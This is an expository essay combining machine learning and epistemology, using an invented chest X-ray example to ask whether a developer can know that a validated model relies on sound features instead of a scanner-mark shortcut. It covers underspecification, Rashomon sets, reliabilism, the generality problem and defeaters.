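# Can developers know that a deployed model uses sound features when validation cannot tell models apart?

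## How a model is chosen, and what validation leaves undecided

In machine learning, an algorithm fits a function to examples, so a programmer doesn't have to write the rules. To build a pneumonia detector, a developer gathers chest X-rays with known diagnoses, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights, a large set of numbers, until its answers mostly match the diagnoses. The usual way to estimate how well the model will do on patients outside the collection is validation. The developer sets aside a random selection of the X-rays before training, then counts how many of them the trained model gets right.

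A high validation score is good evidence that a model will do well on similar patients. It is much weaker evidence about which properties of the image the model uses, because models that use different properties can reach the same score. Only some of those properties will still indicate pneumonia at another hospital. A developer may pick a model and correctly believe that it uses the right ones. The literatures on machine learning and the theory of knowledge both bear on whether the developer *knows* this or has only been lucky.

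### From training run to deployed model

A pipeline is the whole procedure, including data, training and selection, that produces one model. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) describe it formally in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. The pipeline takes data from a training distribution $P$ (the process that generates the examples), searches a class of functions $F$ for one with low average error on $P$, and checks the result on fresh examples drawn at random from $P$. Passing this check supports a guarantee about average performance on future data from $P$, but not on data from anywhere else.

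Training is partly random. The algorithm starts from random weights, goes through the data in random order, a small batch at a time, and often switches off a random part of the network at each step (dropout). A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so changing only the seed normally produces a different model. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, point out that these sources of randomness are standard components of training, which developers include because they help. Developers also deliberately vary other settings, such as how long to train. Each run leaves at least one checkpoint, a saved version of the model that someone could deploy. The developer validates the checkpoints and normally ships the one with the top score.

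*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for fine-tuning open language models, gives an example of choosing a model by its score. Its team fine-tuned models of two sizes under several seeds and found that performance varied noticeably with the seed. They also tried averaging the weights of different runs, but the best average did not always beat the best single run, so they kept the best single run for each size. Few people would object to choosing the top-scoring model when the score is all there is to go on.

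### Twenty chest X-ray models

The following example is invented and tidier than any real case, but it was inspired by real Covid-19 detectors that DeGrave and colleagues examined in 2021. A hospital has an archive of chest X-rays, each with a laboratory diagnosis of pneumonia or no pneumonia. A developer runs one pipeline on the archive 20 times, changing only the seed, and keeps one checkpoint per run. The validation set holds 2,000 images from the same archive. The checkpoints' accuracies range from 93.6% (1,872 images correct) to 94.2% (1,884 correct), and the developer picks the most accurate one.

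Those 12 images amount to a gap of 0.6 percentage points between the best and worst models, which is close to the standard error of a single model's score. For a model with accuracy $p$ tested on $n$ images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 0.53 percentage points when $p = 0.94$ and $n = 2000$. Testing on another 2,000 images from the same archive would typically shift each model's score by about half a point.

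This comparison somewhat understates the developer's ability to tell the checkpoints apart, because all of them are tested on the same images, and an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the others. A paired test removes this shared difficulty by counting only the images that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose there are 60 such images, and the strongest checkpoint gets 36 of them right while the weakest gets the other 24. If the two were equally good, each image would be equally likely to favor either one, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{60} \approx 7.7$. The lead of 12 therefore gives $z = 12/7.7 \approx 1.5$, short of the conventional 1.96. Two equally good checkpoints would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 15 times in 100. These two are also the extremes of 20 checkpoints, the pair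 out of 190 with the widest gap, so even a somewhat larger $z$ would have been weak evidence of a real difference.

Researchers do use this test to compare training runs. *Rethinking Speech Foundation Model Fine-tuning* (2026) compares eight ways of fine-tuning speech models, using the exact version of the paired test (McNemar's test) at the 5% level. It puts every configuration that is not significantly worse than the best into a "top group". Changing only the seed could occasionally move a poor run into that group. By the same rule, all 20 checkpoints in the X-ray example belong in the top group.

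The scores don't show that the 20 checkpoints are of two kinds. Twelve rely on the cloudy patches that pneumonia causes in the lungs, and the other eight rely on marks that a scanner left in the corner of the image. The marks predict pneumonia in the archive because of the hospital's routine. Staff sent every patient whose first film showed cloudy patches to a second scanner, which leaves the marks, and sent nobody else there. The archive keeps only each patient's last film, so the patches and the marks always appear together in it, and each predicts the laboratory diagnosis equally well, with errors in about 6% of cases. At the hospital where the developer plans to deploy the model, the scanner leaves its marks on the images of sick and healthy patients alike, so only the patches indicate pneumonia there. The checkpoint the developer chose, which scored 94.2%, happens to be one of the twelve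 that rely on the patches.

The patches are a *sound feature*, a property of the input whose link to the right answer holds across the conditions of deployment. The marks are a *shortcut*, a property that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably in deployment. Whether a feature is sound or a shortcut therefore depends on where the model is deployed. If the model were used only at the first hospital, and the hospital never changed its routine, the marks would keep predicting the right answer. The *sound share* of a pipeline is the fraction of its tied models that rely on sound features, here 12 in 20, or 60%. *The developer's belief* is the belief that the chosen model relies on sound features and so will generalize to deployment. In the example, this belief is true.

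### Tied models and underspecification

Models are *tied* when their validation results do not justify preferring one to another. The literature calls a set of such models a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one event. Its formal definition uses a loss $L$, a measure of average error, and a tolerance $\epsilon$. The set contains every model whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best:

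$$\mathcal{R}(\epsilon) = \{ f \in F : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{best}}) + \epsilon \}$$

If the loss is the error rate, the best X-ray checkpoint has a loss of 5.8%. An $\epsilon$ of 0.6 percentage points includes all 20 checkpoints, while an $\epsilon$ of 0.1 points includes only those that misclassify at most two more images than the best one.

So the Rashomon set depends heavily on $\epsilon$, and there is no general rule for choosing its value. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) notes that the choice depends on the application. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) study models that predict actions in driving scenes, and they admit any model with at least 95% of the best model's performance on the validation set. All 100 of their decision-tree models qualified, since they lay within 2% of one another, and so did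 32 of their 116 graph neural networks. On the X-rays, the same rule would admit a model with 89.5% accuracy, which gets 94 fewer images right than the best model, a gap few people would call a tie. A published Rashomon set can therefore be much wider than a set of tied models in the sense used here, and its size means little without the tolerance. The set also depends on the class $F$. *Position* (2026), a paper on scientific discovery, observes that a developer can shrink the set by changing the class or adding regularization (a penalty that favors some functions over others).

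D'Amour and colleagues call a pipeline *underspecified* when it could return many models with similar error on $P$. Here the term also means that those models behave differently in deployment, which is where the difficulty arises. Similarly, infinitely many pairs of numbers solve one equation with two unknowns, so which pair a person writes down depends on something other than the equation. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, written for a general audience, D'Amour and Heller (2021) describe underspecification as a gap between the requirements developers have in mind and those the pipeline enforces. The X-ray developer wants a model that bases its predictions on the lungs, but the pipeline enforces only that the model gets archive images right, and the seed determines which of the many such models it returns.

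In experiments, D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in working pipelines for images, text and medical records. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) raises the same worry about neural networks in general, that another training run could produce an equally good model with entirely different internals.

Models can also fail in deployment because of structural mismatch, an older and more familiar problem that D'Amour and colleagues treat separately. They cite a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have used information that is not in the photograph. If so, the ink adds information about the diagnosis, and a model must use it to get the best possible score on such data. The ink will not be there in deployment, where the model is supposed to contribute to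 the doctor's judgment. Every well-trained model will tend to have this fault, so training with another seed will not help, and choosing by validation score favors models that use the shortcut.

In the X-ray example, the marks add no information to the patches, so a model that reads the lungs can score as well as any other, and validation does not favor it over a model that reads the marks. If staff had chosen patients for the second scanner by, say, a blood test, the marks would carry information that the lungs do not, and the example would become a structural mismatch. The puzzle about knowledge and luck belongs mainly to underspecification, because a developer who ships the top scorer under structural mismatch will usually have a false belief about it, and a false belief is not knowledge.

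### Ties that more data would break, and ties that none would

Spieker and colleagues define the Rashomon set in two ways. One definition uses expected loss over the whole distribution $P$, which nobody can compute because nobody has all of $P$. The other uses average loss on a validation set. Two models can tie on the validation set while their true accuracies differ, because the sample is too small. More data breaks such a tie. Suppose the 0.6-point gap between the strongest and weakest X-ray checkpoints were real, and the two kept disagreeing on 3% of further images. Since $z$ grows with the square root of the number of images, about 3,200 images would raise its expected value to 1.96, and about 6,500 would give the developer an 80% chance of a significant result.

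That would settle which checkpoint is more accurate on archive images, but not which one relies on the lungs. To tell a model that uses the lungs from one that uses the marks, the developer needs an image with patches and no marks, or with marks and no patches. The archive has no such image and won't gain one as long as the hospital keeps its routine, so two million validation images from it would not answer the question any better than 2,000 did.

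In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) prove a version of the point for a simplified world in which every variable is 0 or 1 and each depends on certain others by a fixed rule. A rule can be written as a table with a row for every combination of inputs, and observing a combination fills in its row. If $m$ rows are still empty after the learner has seen all its data, then $2^m$ complete tables fit the data perfectly, because each empty row could hold either value. More data will eventually fill some of these rows, but the rows for combinations that the process produces with probability zero will stay empty. With ten empty rows, 1,024 tables fit. If three of the ten can never be filled, at least eight tables will fit however much data the learner sees.

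They also give a lower bound on a learned model's worst-case error. Suppose two tables both fit the data but give different answers on a fraction $d$ of the interventions under consideration (an intervention is a deliberate change to one or more variables). No model can agree with both tables where they conflict, so any model a learner returns must disagree with at least one of them on at least $d/2$ of the interventions. The data do not favor either table as the true one. The bound holds for every method of learning from observation alone and for every sample size.

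The theorem concerns tables of zeros and ones and applies to X-rays only by analogy, but Khanzadeh and colleagues also trained ordinary image networks on a case with the same structure. Their pictures showed three digits, and the hue of the ink tracked the size of the digit. After 60,000 training examples, the networks made no errors on held-out pictures. When the researchers edited a single digit, the networks' answers disagreed with the shape-based labels 26% of the time. Labels based only on hue disagree with the shape-based labels equally often.

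The two kinds of tie are less distinct in practice than in the mathematics. Suppose one archive image in 10,000 did show marks without patches. The separating inputs would then occur, and enough data would reveal the difference. But a validation set of 2,000 images would contain no such image about four times in five, and one or two of them would barely change the measured accuracy.

### Knowledge, safety and luck

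On the traditional account of knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) sets out in detail, a person knows a proposition if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The account requires justification because true belief alone is not enough, since someone who correctly guesses that a coin will land tails did not know that it would.

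Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, argued that justified true belief is not enough for knowledge. In one of his cases, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* retells it, Smith has excellent evidence that Jones owns a Ford. He infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, though he has no idea where Brown is. Jones has just sold the Ford, but Brown is, by coincidence, in Barcelona. Smith's belief is justified and true, yet almost nobody who considers the case would call it knowledge.

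Bertrand Russell described a simpler case in 1948, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* uses as its running example. A woman looks at a clock that reads noon and correctly believes that it is noon, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has good reason for her belief, since clocks are normally reliable and she has no hint that this one has stopped, but she still does not know the time.

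Philosophers have tried to state what goes wrong in such cases, and three of their terms matter for the developer.

A belief is *safe* if it could not easily have been false, given how the person formed it. This sense of the word is unrelated to AI safety. The belief about the clock is unsafe, because the person would have formed a false belief by glancing at the same clock a few minutes earlier or later. Philosophers disagree about how much error is compatible with safety. Timothy Williamson allows no false belief in any situation close to the actual one, while Duncan Pritchard allows a few, as long as they are not in the very closest situations.

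A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it, on the same basis, had it been false. The belief about the clock is also not sensitive, because the clock would have read noon even if it had not been noon. Robert Nozick made sensitivity a requirement for knowledge, but most epistemologists now reject it. One reason is that it seems to rule out ordinary knowledge that something unlikely will not happen. A golf fan surely knows that the 72 players in a tournament will not all make a hole-in-one at the same difficult hole, but the fan would still believe this if they were all going to make one.

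*Veritic luck* is luck in a belief's being true, given how the person formed it. Philosophers usually hold that this kind of luck rules out knowledge. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, counts a belief as lucky to the extent that the same way of forming it would have led to a false belief in situations very similar to the actual one. Someone who is lucky to get their evidence can still know what it shows. A bank teller who happens to look up as the robber's mask slips, and recognizes the bank's president, is lucky to have seen the face but knows who the robber is.

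No analysis of knowledge has won general acceptance, "close" and "easily" are vague, and some philosophers have built cases in which a belief is safe but still seems true by luck. The definitions do help locate the disagreement about the developer. Much of it is about what counts as forming the belief in the same way, and whether eight shortcut models among 20 mean the developer could easily have been wrong.

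### Knowing about an output and knowing about a model

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, has already applied the stopped clock and the safety condition to machine learning, asking whether a user can know that a patient has Covid-19 from a model's label on an X-ray. Vandenburgh answers that the user needs more than a model with a high rate of correct outputs. If the same background details could easily have produced the same label for a healthy patient, the user's belief is unsafe even when the label is correct.

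Whether the developer knows that a model uses sound features is a separate question from whether a user knows that a particular output is right. A radiologist who runs the sound X-ray checkpoint on a clear image may well know that the patient has pneumonia, even if the developer shipped that checkpoint only by luck. A developer with the best possible grounds for thinking that a model uses the lungs may still not know that a particular output is right, since even a sound model in the example is wrong about 6% of the time. One could link the two questions by treating the release of a different checkpoint as something that could easily have happened, in which case the radiologist's belief would also be true partly by luck. Vandenburgh's examples vary the patient and the image but keep the model fixed, which seems the more natural way to read a question about outputs.

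Vandenburgh also gives a toy case that helps clarify what "relies on" should mean. A model has to report whether $x$ is 1, given inputs $x$ and $y$ that are each 0 or 1. It computes $z = x + 0.3xy$ and answers yes when $z$ is above 0.5. The irrelevant input $y$ enters the calculation, and an analysis of the model would probably flag it, but $y$ never changes the answer and the model is always right. Likewise, the test for the developer's belief is whether a feature can change the model's answers under the conditions of deployment. If a lung-reading checkpoint represents the scanner marks internally but they never change a diagnosis, it does not rely on them as a shortcut.

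## The view that a good validation record is enough

A developer who defends the chosen X-ray checkpoint by pointing to its 94.2% can appeal to reliabilism, a theory of justification that Alvin Goldman set out in 1979. It holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it, meaning one that tends to produce true beliefs, even if the believer doesn't understand the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, repeat Goldman's comparison with an espresso machine. Today's good cup makes another likely tomorrow if a reliable machine made it, but not if a bad machine made it by luck.

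For beliefs based on a model's outputs, this kind of reliability is easy to measure without knowing how the model works. Vandenburgh notes that a person who believes whatever a model outputs will be right as often as the model is in the relevant situations. The validation score estimates the model's accuracy on images like those in the archive. Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this estimate is unbiased if nobody used the held-out data to choose the model. The X-ray developer used the same 2,000 images to pick the winner and to score it, so the 94.2% score is biased slightly upward, but testing the model on a fresh sample from the archive would correct that.

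### Drugs, telescopes and randomized trials

*Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, by Ratti and Zuchowski, examines Alex John London's 2019 proposal to judge machine learning models as medicine judges treatments, by testing whether they work. London based his argument on the fact that much of medicine, like machine learning, is opaque and rests on observed associations, with little theory and no known mechanism. Doctors prescribed aspirin, for example, for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. Medical researchers test whether such treatments work, above all in randomized trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance. Researchers have since run such trials on AI systems. In one that Ratti and Zuchowski describe, 80,033 women in a breast-screening program had their scans read either by two people or by one person and an AI system. The initial results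 showed similar rates of cancer detection, and the staff in the AI group had much less work.

A similar argument can be made from the history of scientific instruments. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, points out that alchemists tested acidity with litmus centuries before anyone had the concept of pH, and that Galileo kept improving his telescopes although the optics of his day could not account for refraction. Anyone who thinks we must be able to explain how an instrument works before we trust it has to explain what justified Galileo's belief in the moons of Jupiter.

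These are good reasons to reject a general demand for understanding, but they give the X-ray developer less support, because a randomized trial supports stronger conclusions than a validation score does. The archive resembles a trial in which every patient who took the new drug also took an old one. However many patients recover, the doctors can't tell which drug helped. Randomization breaks up such pairings, but nobody randomized which patients went to the second scanner. A proper counterpart to a drug trial would test the chosen checkpoint on patients at the hospital that will use it. Ratti and Zuchowski treat the comparison with drugs as a source of research strategies, not as proof that trials will establish for models what they establish for drugs. They also note that shortcuts are usually discovered only after a model starts making mistakes.

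### Computational reliabilism

The most developed version of the view is *computational reliabilism*. Durán and Formanek devised it for computer simulations, which run through far too many steps for a person to check. On their account, a researcher is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is a reliable process, and four sources can show that it is:

- verification, which checks that the program correctly carries out the intended mathematics, and validation, which compares its results with measurements of the world;
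- robustness analysis, which checks whether models built in different ways give the same result;
- a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations;
- the knowledge of experts, which Durán and Formanek consider weak evidence by itself.

Grote and colleagues report that Durán and Jongsma applied the account to medical AI in 2021. Durán's *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to machine learning in general and sorts the indicators of reliability into three types. The first concerns technical performance, including accuracy and tolerance of changed conditions. The second concerns how well the algorithm fits established scientific concepts and theories. The third is social and includes debate among specialists and attempts to replicate results.

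Durán argues that accuracy alone does not justify belief, citing a notorious 2016 study in which Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network on about 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals. The network was about 95% accurate. When they retrained it on randomly assigned labels, its accuracy dropped to 48%, about what guessing would achieve. The drop was evidence that the original labels correlated with something visible in the photographs, but not that this had anything to do with crime. Durán objects that no accepted theory connects facial features with criminality, so high accuracy gives no reason to believe that a particular person is a criminal.

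The leading reliabilists about computation do not hold that a validation score is enough. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) describe reliability as a system's disposition to give adequate results across the kinds of cases people use it for. Their indicators of reliability include tests on data from elsewhere and stress tests for changes that the developers can foresee. If the X-ray developer had collected such evidence, few people would object to the belief that the checkpoint is sound.

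But some of the indicators are less helpful than they look. Robustness analysis gives little support to the X-ray checkpoints, even though 20 of them agree closely on the archive. Durán and Formanek follow the philosopher Michael Weisberg in asking for models that differ in structure, and the 20 differ only in their seeds. They also learned from the same images, so they would agree on the archive whether they used the patches or the marks.

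A history of successful use has a similar limit to a larger archive. Two good years at the first hospital would not show whether a checkpoint relies on patches or marks. Durán mentions IBM's Watson for Oncology, which did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Ten patients at the new hospital could reveal more than two years at the first. Suppose that one in five patients at the new hospital has pneumonia. A checkpoint that relies on the marks will report pneumonia for everyone, since every image there has them, and will be right about 20% of the time. The chance that it gets eight or more of ten patients right is less than one in 10,000.

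Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, sees computational reliabilism as an attempt to solve or avoid the problem of opacity. Ferrario and colleagues report that Alvarado's more recent criticism stresses a system's internal properties, and they reply that access to those properties can strengthen the case for reliability but is often optional. Grote and colleagues raise another difficulty, which is that expert endorsement and a record of use count for a lot only where a field already knows how to evaluate such systems, and machine learning often upsets a field's standards of evaluation. For instance, people still dispute how far judges should rely on algorithmic risk estimates.

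### Instruments, experts and neural networks

Duede believes that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning, but denies that past accuracy justifies them. The record of deep learning as a whole doesn't justify this reliance, partly because nobody has counted the failed attempts. A particular model's record on held-out data is better evidence, but it is not enough by itself because of underspecification. Duede adds that many real quantities have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which extreme cases are common enough to matter and too varied for any test set to cover.

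Duede distinguishes two sorts of instrument that scientists trust for different reasons, neither of which applies to a trained network. In a Geiger counter, a particle of radiation knocks an electron loose in a gas, that electron frees others, and the device registers the resulting charge. Scientists can trust the counter without a full theory of it once careful tests have established the conditions under which it works, because the physical process will go on operating in the same way. A computer simulation has no such causal link to the thing it simulates. Scientists trust it because they know which mathematical principles it applies and when those principles hold. A trained network also lacks the causal link, and nobody wrote down the principles that its weights carry out.

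Duede also does not think that a network can be treated like a human expert. Experts are reliable because they have good reasons for their claims, and trusting them also involves believing that they are honest and mean well. Scientists do not have this kind of relationship with the processing inside a network.

The contrast with instruments is perhaps a matter of degree, since people also trusted early thermometers because of observed correlations. But two Geiger counters from the same production line respond to the same thing, while a developer's models may pass the same validation and respond to different things. If eight of every twenty counters responded to the color of the wall, no buyer would be reassured that all twenty had passed a test in which the radioactive samples always stood against a red wall.

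### The kind of error

The philosopher Paul Humphreys argued in a 2020 talk that reliabilists pay too much attention to how often a system errs and too little to how it errs. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, retell his example of Roger, who identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly but once in a while calls a cube a hippopotamus. Such a mistake casts doubt on Roger's correct answers too, because it suggests that he wasn't recognizing cubes the way everyone had assumed. In a medical case that Rathkopf and Heinrichs add, an oncologist who has been right in 950 of 1,000 cases disagrees with an AI system that has been right in 990. They deny that the system's verdict is always the better justified one, as it would be if only the frequency of errors mattered. Their reason is that people have a rough idea of the mistakes doctors make but not of those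 the system makes.

Humphreys proposed also requiring that no output be further from the truth than some agreed limit. Rathkopf and Heinrichs see two problems with this requirement. First, nobody can test every input, so the most a developer can report is that no error beyond the limit has turned up yet. Second, a hospital that followed the rule could have to give up a more accurate model for a less accurate one whose mistakes look more familiar.

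Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* takes the objection seriously but argues that reliabilism can answer it. An error that does not recur when the algorithm runs again is bad luck and no reason to stop trusting the algorithm. If an error does recur, users should suspend their trust only in the conditions that produce it. For example, if a face-recognition system fails on people in masks, they should stop trusting it where people wear masks but keep trusting it elsewhere. Sometimes an error shows that developers missed a necessary check, as when NarxCare, a system that scores patients' risk of drug misuse, flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were in her name.

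Rerunning a trained network is a weak test because the network normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, so almost all of its errors would count as systematic. Retraining with new seeds is more informative because it shows whether an error is specific to one checkpoint or common among the models that the pipeline produces.

Humphreys's point also needs adjusting to fit the X-ray example. Rathkopf and Heinrichs concede that when the only possible answers are "disease" and "no disease", it is unclear whether any answer could be as wildly wrong as "hippopotamus". But an error can still be revealing because of the image it occurs on. If a checkpoint classified a patient with clear lungs and a mark in the corner of the film as having pneumonia, the developer would learn more about its features from that one mistake than from all 116 errors that the chosen checkpoint made in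 validation. The archive, though, contains no image on which a checkpoint that relies on the marks would make that mistake.

### Two reliabilities

The 94% is a rate of correct diagnoses, whereas the developer's belief is about the checkpoint's features. A reliabilist should therefore ask how often the developer's way of arriving at *that* belief leads to the truth. The two quantities are

$$r_{\text{output}} = P(\text{diagnosis correct} \mid \text{archive image}) \approx 0.94$$

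$$r_{\text{model}} = P(\text{chosen model sound} \mid \text{pipeline}) = \frac{12}{20} = 0.60$$

where the second figure treats the 20 runs as typical of the pipeline. Neither fixes the other. Longer training might raise all 20 checkpoints to 95% and leave the sound share at 60%. Conversely, if the patches were faint and the scanner left no marks, every checkpoint might rely on the lungs and none might do better than 75%.

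An example from Vandenburgh helps explain why the validation score doesn't affect how often the developer is right. If 2% of patients have a disease, a detector that never reports it is right 98% of the time, though its output doesn't depend on who is ill. Similarly, a developer who always believes that the top scorer is sound reaches the same conclusion after every run, and so is right exactly as often as the top scorer is sound. Since sound and shortcut checkpoints score alike, that is 60% of the time, and it would still be 60% if the winning score were 99%.

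If one patient in five at the new hospital is ill, a sound checkpoint will be right about 94% of the time and a shortcut checkpoint about 20%. The average accuracy over many runs of the pipeline is $0.6 \times 0.94 + 0.4 \times 0.20 \approx 0.64$, but no hospital would see that accuracy, because it would get either a good diagnostic tool or one that labels every healthy patient as having pneumonia.

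Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, observe that a reliable process must at least yield more true beliefs than false ones. The developer's rule, which is right 60% of the time, meets this minimum. But Schmidt and Blatt also argue that the threshold should rise with the moral stakes. A method that is wrong two times in five seems unlikely to meet the threshold for diagnosing pneumonia.

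A reliabilist might answer that nobody needs the belief about features, since only the diagnoses affect patients, and the checkpoint the developer shipped gives reliable diagnoses. The radiologist who uses it may be justified in believing its diagnoses. But the developer had to decide whether to release the checkpoint before it had made any diagnoses at the new hospital. To decide, the developer needed a reason to think that the 94% would carry over, and whether it would depends on the features the checkpoint uses.

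### Which process should count?

The 60% figure depends on how one describes what the developer did. Every belief results from a process that fits many descriptions, some broad and some narrow, and a reliabilist needs a principled way to choose among them. Epistemologists call this the generality problem.

| Description of the process | How often "this model is sound" would be true |
|---|---|
| Choosing models by validation score, in all of machine learning | Unknown; depends on how common shortcuts are |
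| Choosing the top scorer from this pipeline, trained on this archive | 60% |
| Choosing the top scorer from this pipeline, with the 20 seeds actually used | 100% |

The last row is correct because, with the same seeds, data and hardware settings, the pipeline returns the same 20 checkpoints and always selects the sound one that the developer shipped. A description this narrow makes every true belief reliable and every false one unreliable, so calling a belief reliable adds nothing to calling it true.

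Juan Comesaña proposed in 2006 that the description should mention the evidence on which the person based the belief. The X-ray developer relied on validation scores, not on the seeds, so this proposal rules out the last row. That seems right, but the proposal doesn't settle which of the first two rows to use, because "a high validation score" describes the evidence in both.

In 2004, James Beebe proposed, roughly, using the broadest class of cases in which the person uses the same procedure and which no further factor divides into parts with different rates of truth. This creates a problem in the X-ray example, where the seed is such a factor because some seeds lead to sound checkpoints and others don't. Unless something excludes the seed, Beebe's rule leads back to the last row.

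As Grote and colleagues summarize it, Stefan Buijsman's answer is to measure reliability over a local range of circumstances similar to the actual ones. The range must be wide enough to show that the link between input and output is not accidental. Training runs that differ from the actual one in a single arbitrary number are surely similar to it, so this answer supports the middle row. It also brings reliabilism close to the safety condition.

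Schmidt and Blatt add that the process includes whatever the person does with the computer's output. If a robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may conclude that there is certainly a door, while an engineer who knows the system will be more careful. The same display can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one for another. Similarly, one developer may read 94.2% as a fact about archive images, and another may read it as a sign of sound features. The first developer's process is very reliable, but the second's is only as reliable as the sound share is high.

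The most promising defense of the view that validation is enough appeals to the general record of models chosen by validation score. If such models nearly always turned out to be sound, a developer with no special reason for worry could rely on that record, much as people rely on printed timetables. Whether they do is an empirical question, and experiments on models with tied validation scores bear on it. But even a good general record would stop helping a developer who had learned of a reason to doubt their own pipeline.

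### Learning that tied models diverge

A developer may believe that a model is sound because it scored well, then discover that other models with the same score rely on a shortcut. The chosen model may still be sound, but its score is no longer a reason to think so. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, because it removes the reason for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. Similarly, someone who believes a wall is red because it looks red loses that reason on learning that a red lamp is shining on it, even though the lamp is no evidence that the wall is white.

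Reliabilists allow for defeaters. Goldman's 1979 account requires that the person have no other reliable process available that would have led them to give up the belief if they had used it as well. Durán adds a similar condition to computational reliabilism, under which trust in an indicator is warranted unless a better one is available whose use would overturn the belief.

Under rules of this form, two developers who did the same things and had the same evidence can differ in justification because one of them happened to get a better random seed. Suppose each developer could easily have obtained 50 diagnosed images from the new hospital but never asked for them. If a developer's chosen checkpoint is sound, it would have passed the test and the developer would have kept the belief, so the unused test does not defeat the justification. If the checkpoint relies on the marks, the test would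 have overturned the belief, so the justification is defeated. Some reliabilists would accept this difference. Others will feel that, on a correct theory of justification, both developers are at fault for not running the test.

Once a developer learns that tied models diverge, the undercutting applies to both. How much it weakens the developer's belief depends on what they learned. D'Amour and colleagues found divergence in several working pipelines. For a developer with a different pipeline, this is like hearing that some rooms in the building have red lamps. It is a reason for caution, and perhaps for checking, but it doesn't show that the belief has lost all its support. Evidence about the developer's own pipeline is more serious. For example, the developer could run all 20 checkpoints on undiagnosed images from the new hospital and find that twelve classify some patients as having pneumonia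 and eight classify every patient as having it.

In that case the defeater also indicates a remedy, since hardly any hospital has only pneumonia patients. A reliabilist can fairly reply that defeat need not be permanent, because further evidence can restore the justification, as it would if someone switched off the lamp and the wall still looked red. But the validation record plays no part in restoring it.

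### Evidence about the evidence

Suppose another hospital assigns patients to its scanners at random, so the scanner marks there predict nothing, and all 20 of its checkpoints rely on the lungs. Its developer gets the same validation scores as the first developer and has never thought about scanners. Does this second developer know that the chosen model is sound?

Externalists say a belief is justified if the process that produced it is in fact reliable. The second developer's process is reliable, so on this view the belief is justified and can be knowledge, even though the developer couldn't explain why. Internalists say justification depends on what is accessible to the believer. The two developers have the same scores and the same ignorance about scanners, so internalists would call them equally justified. If the first developer lacks knowledge, it is hard to see what entitles the second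 to claim it.

The case for externalism is that requiring evidence that one's evidence is good may lead to an endless regress. The validation score, for example, depends on the laboratory diagnoses, whose accuracy some other test must have established, and that test needs support too. Small children also know that there is milk on the table without having any views on the reliability of eyesight. The objection is that a developer deciding whether to ship a model cannot look up the true sound share, so being told that they are justified if their pipeline is reliable does not help them work out whether it is.

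Durán and Formanek try to combine the two positions. A user may rely on a simulation without first proving it reliable, but anyone who cites a test as evidence of its reliability must have reasons for trusting the test. Their example is a simulation of how neighborhoods become segregated. If the generator meant to scatter the residents at random doesn't do so, the results are worthless, however carefully the researchers checked the rest. They admit that they cannot say where the chain of reliable processes ends. Schmidt and Blatt argue that people who act on a system's results do need reasons they can give, because nobody has the external point of view from which its true reliability is visible. Most users cannot assemble such reasons themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt assign much of the work to certifying bodies. This makes the chain longer, but the people doing the checking are equipped to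 do it.

Another objection to externalism is that it makes evidence of reliability too easy to get. In an example Jonathan Vogel gave in 2000, a driver named Roxanne trusts her fuel gauge, which is reliable, without ever having checked it. She sees that it reads "full", believes on that basis that the tank is full, and notes that the gauge was right on this occasion. After doing this many times, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Epistemologists call this procedure bootstrapping. Every step used a reliable process, so a reliabilist seems bound to say that Roxanne now knows the gauge is reliable, although she has only compared it with itself. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which a source can give a person knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable.

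A developer could do the same with a model by taking 500 undiagnosed images from the new hospital, accepting the checkpoint's diagnoses as true, and counting how often the checkpoint was right. The count would be 500 out of 500. A natural reliabilist reply is to assess the whole procedure, not just its steps. Bootstrapping leads to the conclusion that every gauge and every checkpoint is reliable, whether it is or not, so it is an unreliable way to find out which ones are.

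Ordinary validation is not bootstrapping in this sense, because the laboratory diagnoses are independent of the model. A shortcut checkpoint with poor accuracy on the archive would have failed. But a developer who takes success on held-out archive images as evidence that the archive resembles the new hospital is arguing in a circle, because the model would have scored the same on those images whatever the new hospital was like.

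Spelda and Stritecky, in *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, think that any justification for claims about reliability beyond the tested data is circular. Inferring from the test set to deployment assumes that the two are alike in the relevant respects. Statistical learning theory cannot justify this assumption, because it already assumes that all the data come from one distribution. Past successes of the same inference cannot justify it either, because relying on them assumes that the future will resemble the past.

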